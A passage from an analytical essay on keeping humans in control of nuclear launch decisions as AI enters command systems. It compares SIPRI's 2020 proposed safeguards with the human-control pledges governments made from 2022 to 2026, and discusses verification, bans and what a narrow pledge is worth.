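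The experiment made the threat easier to believe than it would be in reality. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to wonder whether Putin was bluffing. Russia could hardly prove that he wasn't by publishing the source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. A leader can also make a threat considerably more credible without automation, by making it explicit. In the first survey, the share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 per cent after a vague threat to 56 per cent after an explicit one, counting the automated and human-controlled versions together.

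Boulanin's safeguards are for governments that want to avoid accidents. Although Horowitz contributed to the collection that Boulanin edited in 2019, the safeguards don't address the motive of a government that automates its threats because it benefits when others fear an accident. The 2020 report comes closest to doing so in a scenario where a state resorts to nuclear weapons because it is losing a conventional war, but AI plays only a secondary part there.

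Boulanin does give a reason for the threatening state to be afraid as well. Its sensors would have to distinguish a NATO strike aircraft from everything else in the sky over a war zone, and a mistake would start a nuclear exchange that its leaders hadn't chosen. Schwartz and Horowitz agree that most leaders would not take the risk. They oppose adopting such systems and favour an international ban.

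### A ban on full automation or a duty of human control

Boulanin and colleagues consider two possible agreements, one prohibiting fully automated nuclear command and control and the other requiring states to keep meaningful human control of the launch decision. Most workshop participants thought it was too early for any new arms control agreement on AI, but full automation was the only use of the technology that made all of them uncomfortable.

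They argued that full automation would be morally wrong and would greatly increase the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation. The argument about risk weakens as machines become more reliable, but the moral argument does not necessarily weaken, and it supports human decision-making even when the software is fully explainable. The report leaves the moral argument undeveloped. Schwartz and Horowitz quote a fuller version from two other scholars, Cox and Williams, who argue that the consequences of nuclear use require accountable human beings to make the moral judgement. Lin thinks the decision calls for wisdom, compassion and mercy, and for people who genuinely fear nuclear war, though he leaves open whether computers might one day have such qualities.

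A ban would draw a clear line, and states could accept it while keeping every other use of AI that they value. But it would also leave a large gap. Lin imagines a chain in which software does everything from reading the sensors to giving the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. Because the leader must still approve the recommendation, the system isn't fully automated and the ban would permit it, even though the leader knows only what the software has reported.

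A duty of meaningful human control would rule that system out, or at least give critics grounds to object to it. Agreeing on what the duty requires is difficult. SIPRI found broad support for human control in 2025, but states had not defined which actions people must oversee. Many states could therefore sign up to a duty that changes very little. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that states could also agree on specific safeguards, which would make the duty more concrete. For example, a rule that two independent sensors must confirm an attack is much easier to interpret than the word "meaningful".

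Neither agreement would be easy to verify. To confirm that a command system has no automatic mode, inspectors would have to read its code, and no nuclear-armed state is likely to let them. A duty of human control would be even harder to check, because inspectors would also need to know how much time and information the leader would have in a crisis. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a ban might have no verification provisions, like the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. That precedent isn't very reassuring, because the Soviet Union joined the convention and still ran a large secret biological weapons programme.

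### Lin's case for self-restraint

Lin goes further and calls any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command "fundamentally unverifiable". Inspectors with access to a computer would still have to see the code actually running on it, and a determined cheat could disguise its purpose. States would also give up useful capabilities without knowing whether their rivals had done the same. He concludes that states should not rely on such agreements to protect their nuclear forces.

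This argument is strong against a treaty on, say, AI that helps to find submarines, because a state that secretly violated it could gain the ability to destroy its rival's deterrent. It is weaker against a ban on automated launch. If a rival cheated, a state that kept humans in charge of its launch decisions would still have its weapons and could retaliate. And a government that wanted to use automation as a threat would have to announce it, which would expose the violation without an inspection. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that a ban may be impossible to verify, but they think a public commitment would make the consequences of breaking it worse, especially if countries also wrote it into domestic law. A ban would still be hard to enforce against a secret system for retaliation, as Perimetr was.

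Lin puts more faith in what each state does with its own forces. He considers an application of AI less risky when mistakes have minor consequences, people have time to review the output, and they can compare it with a known right answer. It also helps if civilian industry already does something similar, the rest of the system can work without the AI, and an independent mechanism can limit the damage when it fails. By these criteria, predicting which missile parts need replacing is much less risky than recommending a response to an attack, where the stakes are enormous, time is short and there may be no known right answer. Lin's criteria also offer a way to decide which parts of the nuclear forces are "most critical", which Boulanin and colleagues never specify exactly.

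He also argues that AI could strengthen human control. The US military continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, such as financial trouble, drug misuse or security violations. Software could sort through this information and flag cases for a person to review. It could also help keep intruders away from the weapons by recognising authorised staff, for example by the way they walk.

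The personnel checks fit Boulanin's position well, since a person reviews each case and usually has time to correct an error. Access control fits less well, because software that failed to recognise a legitimate officer during an attack could block an order the president had properly given. Boulanin and colleagues would want reliable testing before machine learning was used to control access.

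## How government pledges compare with his position

When Boulanin and his co-authors published their report in June 2020, no formal agreement stopped a nuclear-armed state from fully automating its command and control. Governments have since made several pledges to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, though none is a treaty. Because the report came first, the safeguards it proposed are the natural standard for judging these pledges.

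### The pledges of 2022 to 2024

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the first pledge on 29 July 2022, in a working paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The pledge's main commitment, quoted by Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, is to "maintain human control and involvement" for all actions "critical to informing and executing ...". The commitment therefore covers the leader's decision and the steps before and after it, such as an officer telling the president that missiles are on the way or a crew launching a missile.

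The three governments also referred to procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis", which is the closest they came to Boulanin's worry about speed. Such procedures are hard to reconcile with the United States' policy of keeping the option to launch its land-based missiles on warning.

A working paper records the policy of the states that submit it and is not legally binding. According to SIPRI's October 2025 report, the United States made much the same commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In that policy, which a later president can rewrite, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use.

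The United States then had trouble winning wider support. In February 2023 it put the same language into a draft declaration on military AI, but it removed that language from the version it opened to other states that November. Su and colleagues report that the official explanation was that consultations with allies had shown the subject needed "much more discussion". According to SIPRI's October report, officials from states without nuclear weapons had also objected in closed-door meetings. They feared that a promise of human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate.

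Boulanin's safeguards don't address that objection, because they are meant to prevent mistakes and would still let a leader order a deliberate strike. But dropping the sentence didn't take that decision away from leaders either. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed a declaration that contained no nuclear commitment.

The Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document from the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in September 2024, repeats the sentence from the 2022 working paper. More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, including four with nuclear weapons: France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document.

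Two months later, China accepted a shorter statement. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments' accounts of the meeting said the two leaders had stressed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, they had never agreed on this before, and China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months. The leaders did not sign an agreement. The commitment is one sentence in the accounts of their meeting, along with a remark about the need to consider the technology's risks carefully.

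### What Trump and Xi added in 2026

Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting, and Su and colleagues wondered what would become of the commitment under President Donald Trump. Part of the answer came in September 2026, when Xi visited the White House. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, quotes China's account of the talks, in which Xi said that "AI must be kept under human control". He was referring to AI in general, and the White House had not published its own account by the next morning. Hours before the meeting, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

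CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the visit produced an agreement between the two governments to establish a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Such a channel could help in a crisis like the imagined one near Murmansk, though it would connect only Washington and Beijing.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this will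 work.

A nuclear strike is a major military operation, so the understanding presumably covers it. But the reported remarks mention neither nuclear weapons nor the Lima statement, and they can hardly be called a reaffirmation. They also set a lower standard, because someone who presses a button on a computer's recommendation is involved in the launch without controlling it. Bessent spoke of people being involved in decisions that the AI "makes", whereas Boulanin wants people to make the decision themselves. It would be unfair to read much into one verb from a television interview, but no published text gives better wording.

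### What the pledges cover

The human-control commitments compare with the 2020 proposals as follows:

| Commitment | Launch decision | Information behind it | Early warning | Testing | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulanin and colleagues' proposals (2020) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not essential |
| Working paper by France, the UK and the US (2022) | Yes | Yes | By implication | No | No |
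| REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024) | Yes | Yes | By implication | For military AI in general | No |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Trump–Xi understanding, as Bessent described it (2026) | By implication | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Every government in the table accepts Boulanin's central requirement or something close to it. They differ most over what happens before the decision. Under the Lima statement, a government could build the chain Lin imagines, in which the leader only approves what the software recommends, and argue that the leader still controls the decision. The 2022 wording would also require the government to show that people control the critical steps that inform the leader.

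The difference matters a great deal for China. SIPRI's October report notes American claims that China may be moving towards launch on warning, and quotes Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese rocket force officer, as saying that China can retaliate before an enemy's weapons land. If that is right, China would be relying heavily on early warning, which its pledge with the United States doesn't cover.

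Even the broader wording is vague, because states have never fully explained which actions they consider "critical to informing" a decision. One government might count software filtering radar signals, while another might count only an officer briefing the president, and both could say they were keeping the same promise.

A pledge may mean little when time is short, as the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 showed. India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

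Pakistan had endorsed the Blueprint eight months earlier. Its leaders could have kept a human in the loop during that half-minute, but they could hardly have understood the situation well enough to exercise human control. According to SIPRI, the episode gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI to respond faster, which is the speed paradox Boulanin and colleagues described in 2020. The guidance software was in an Indian missile on a conventional strike, so none of the commitments in the table covered it.

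The pledges also mostly leave out testing. The Blueprint calls for more work on testing military AI but, unlike the 2020 report, doesn't make the use of AI in the most critical nuclear systems depend on the results. The British Ministry of Defence told Parliament in 2025 that it was researching the risks of AI in "sensitive applications". This is sensible, but it leaves the government free to act before the research is finished.

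The pledges' lack of verification departs less from the 2020 report, which did not insist on verification. Su and colleagues think verification would require access to nuclear systems that is practically impossible to get, even between states that cooperate.

### Russia, China and the missing P5 pledge

In October 2025, the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), still had no formal joint declaration on human control. SIPRI nevertheless concluded that they had broadly accepted the principle as an "implicit norm".

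The United States had raised AI in nuclear command with the other four P5 states, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to declare that only humans would control nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues report that Russia was reluctant to negotiate a shared commitment. The P5's regular talks had stalled after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The five may also be wary of any limit that leaves out India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan.

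Russia has no clear official position on AI in nuclear forces. The best evidence of its view is an interview that Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces, gave to a Russian newspaper in December 2024. SIPRI quotes him as saying that "replacing a human is currently impractical" for a decision on nuclear use, because Russia had not fully studied even the AI it was introducing for some routine work.

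The word "currently" makes this much weaker than Boulanin's position. Karakaev based his argument on the technology being immature, whereas Boulanin and colleagues would require a person to authorise the launch however good the technology became. Karakaev added that such powerful weapons need "constant human attention", which sounds more lasting, and Western studies find that Russian experts broadly favour keeping people in charge. Still, an interview and expert opinion are weak evidence that human control is a norm in the country that built Perimetr.

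Russia has also resisted detailed wording in talks on autonomous weapons, where it has argued that discussing "forms and degrees of human involvement" is inappropriate. It would probably accept a joint pledge only if the text were about as brief as the Lima statement.

China's reasons are less clear. It did not endorse the Blueprint in September 2024 but accepted the narrower sentence in November. Perhaps the shorter text was easier to accept, or perhaps Xi preferred to make the commitment directly to an American president. China was not opposed to human responsibility in general, since it had proposed in a 2021 position paper that every state set up a mechanism to ensure it in military AI.

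The three largest nuclear powers issued a joint text on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders of China, Russia and the United States declared that nuclear war must never be fought and pledged dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Vladimir Putin said the declaration would not force any country to comply. France and the United Kingdom were not part of it, so it isn't a P5 pledge. It could still lead to talks in which the three discuss AI. The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) quotes Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, who thought the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained negotiations on smaller arsenals.

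States without nuclear weapons have pressed the issue through the United Nations and the NPT. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/239 on military AI, which builds on the REAIM summit and calls for dialogue and respect for international law. Su and colleagues class it with general initiatives on military AI. Ahead of the 2026 NPT review conference, the Stockholm Initiative, a group of states, submitted a working paper on how AI could contribute to nuclear use. It listed design flaws, biased data and malicious use among the dangers. That list is closer to Boulanin's account of the risk than anything the nuclear powers have agreed. However, the treaty's members decide by consensus, and as of early 2025 they had not reached it at a review conference since 2010.

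### The argument for going beyond a human in the loop

Boulanin's colleagues at SIPRI argue that governments have focused too much on the final launch decision. Having a person approve every launch doesn't prevent automation bias or a nuclear crisis that begins with AI in conventional weapons. SIPRI quotes two other experts, Saltini and Pan, who call commitments to human control "little more than an illusion of safety" unless they are backed by benchmarks and a system of governance.

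Su and colleagues propose building on the existing pledges in two stages. First, all nine nuclear-armed states would commit to human control over nuclear decisions. They would then identify the systems where AI worries them most and agree on technical limits for each. A similar two-part approach has gained support in the talks on autonomous weapons, where some states want to prohibit certain weapons and regulate the rest.

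SIPRI's October report suggests some such limits, including an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. The ban might have to cover every uncrewed platform able to carry a nuclear warhead, because a state could otherwise evade it by calling its drones conventional. The obvious example of an autonomous nuclear weapon system is Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is allegedly developing. A Russian president could personally order one to sea and claim to have kept human control over the decision to use it, even if software then guided it for days and chose when to attack. The proposed ban would help fill the "blind spot" that Boulanin complained of in 2018.

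Another suggestion is to regulate how armed forces use AI-enabled equipment, following the US-Soviet agreements of 1972 on incidents at sea and 1989 on dangerous military activities. Such rules avoid part of the verification problem, because a navy can see that a drone has come too close to its submarine without inspecting the drone's code. They would also address the stray vehicles and misread manoeuvres that concern Boulanin and his co-authors.

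Much of the remaining work would be domestic. States could set stricter safety standards for AI in nuclear systems, include AI in their reviews of how those systems might fail, and publish national policies on its use. Cooperating states could develop common ways to assess the risks. Boulanin and colleagues had proposed published policies and better testing five years earlier in their 2020 report, which the later SIPRI work mostly extends on these points.

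### What a narrow pledge is worth

The best argument for a narrow pledge is that rivals will actually make it, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. Keeping a human in the loop reduces the risk of nuclear use by mistake without requiring any state to change its forces or strategy, and they expect any multilateral rules in the near future to be similar.

The Brandon Sun explains that China has little reason to accept limits on warheads, since Russia and the United States are each believed to have more than 5,000, far more than China. By contrast, all three countries would have the same obligation under a promise that people will make the launch decision, however many weapons they have.

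A government that promises not to automate its launch decisions may be giving up something it never wanted, which is a reason to doubt the promise's value. The promise would matter more later, if weapons became faster or a new leader was tempted to automate those decisions. Officials who opposed automation could then point to a public commitment, and other governments could ask why it no longer applied.

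A narrow pledge could also be a first step towards a fuller one, though the evidence so far is mixed. Two years after Lima, China and the United States have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and President Trump, who shares few of Biden's views on AI, has apparently endorsed some form of human involvement. But neither government has said publicly what human control requires, and Bessent's version of the pledge is vaguer than the earlier one.

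SIPRI suggests that states could return to the sentence the United States dropped from its declaration in 2023. France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States already accept that wording. For China, it would mean extending what Xi accepted in Lima to the actions that inform and carry out a decision. China's pledge would then cover early warning without limiting any warheads, though Chinese and American officials would still have to agree on which actions count.
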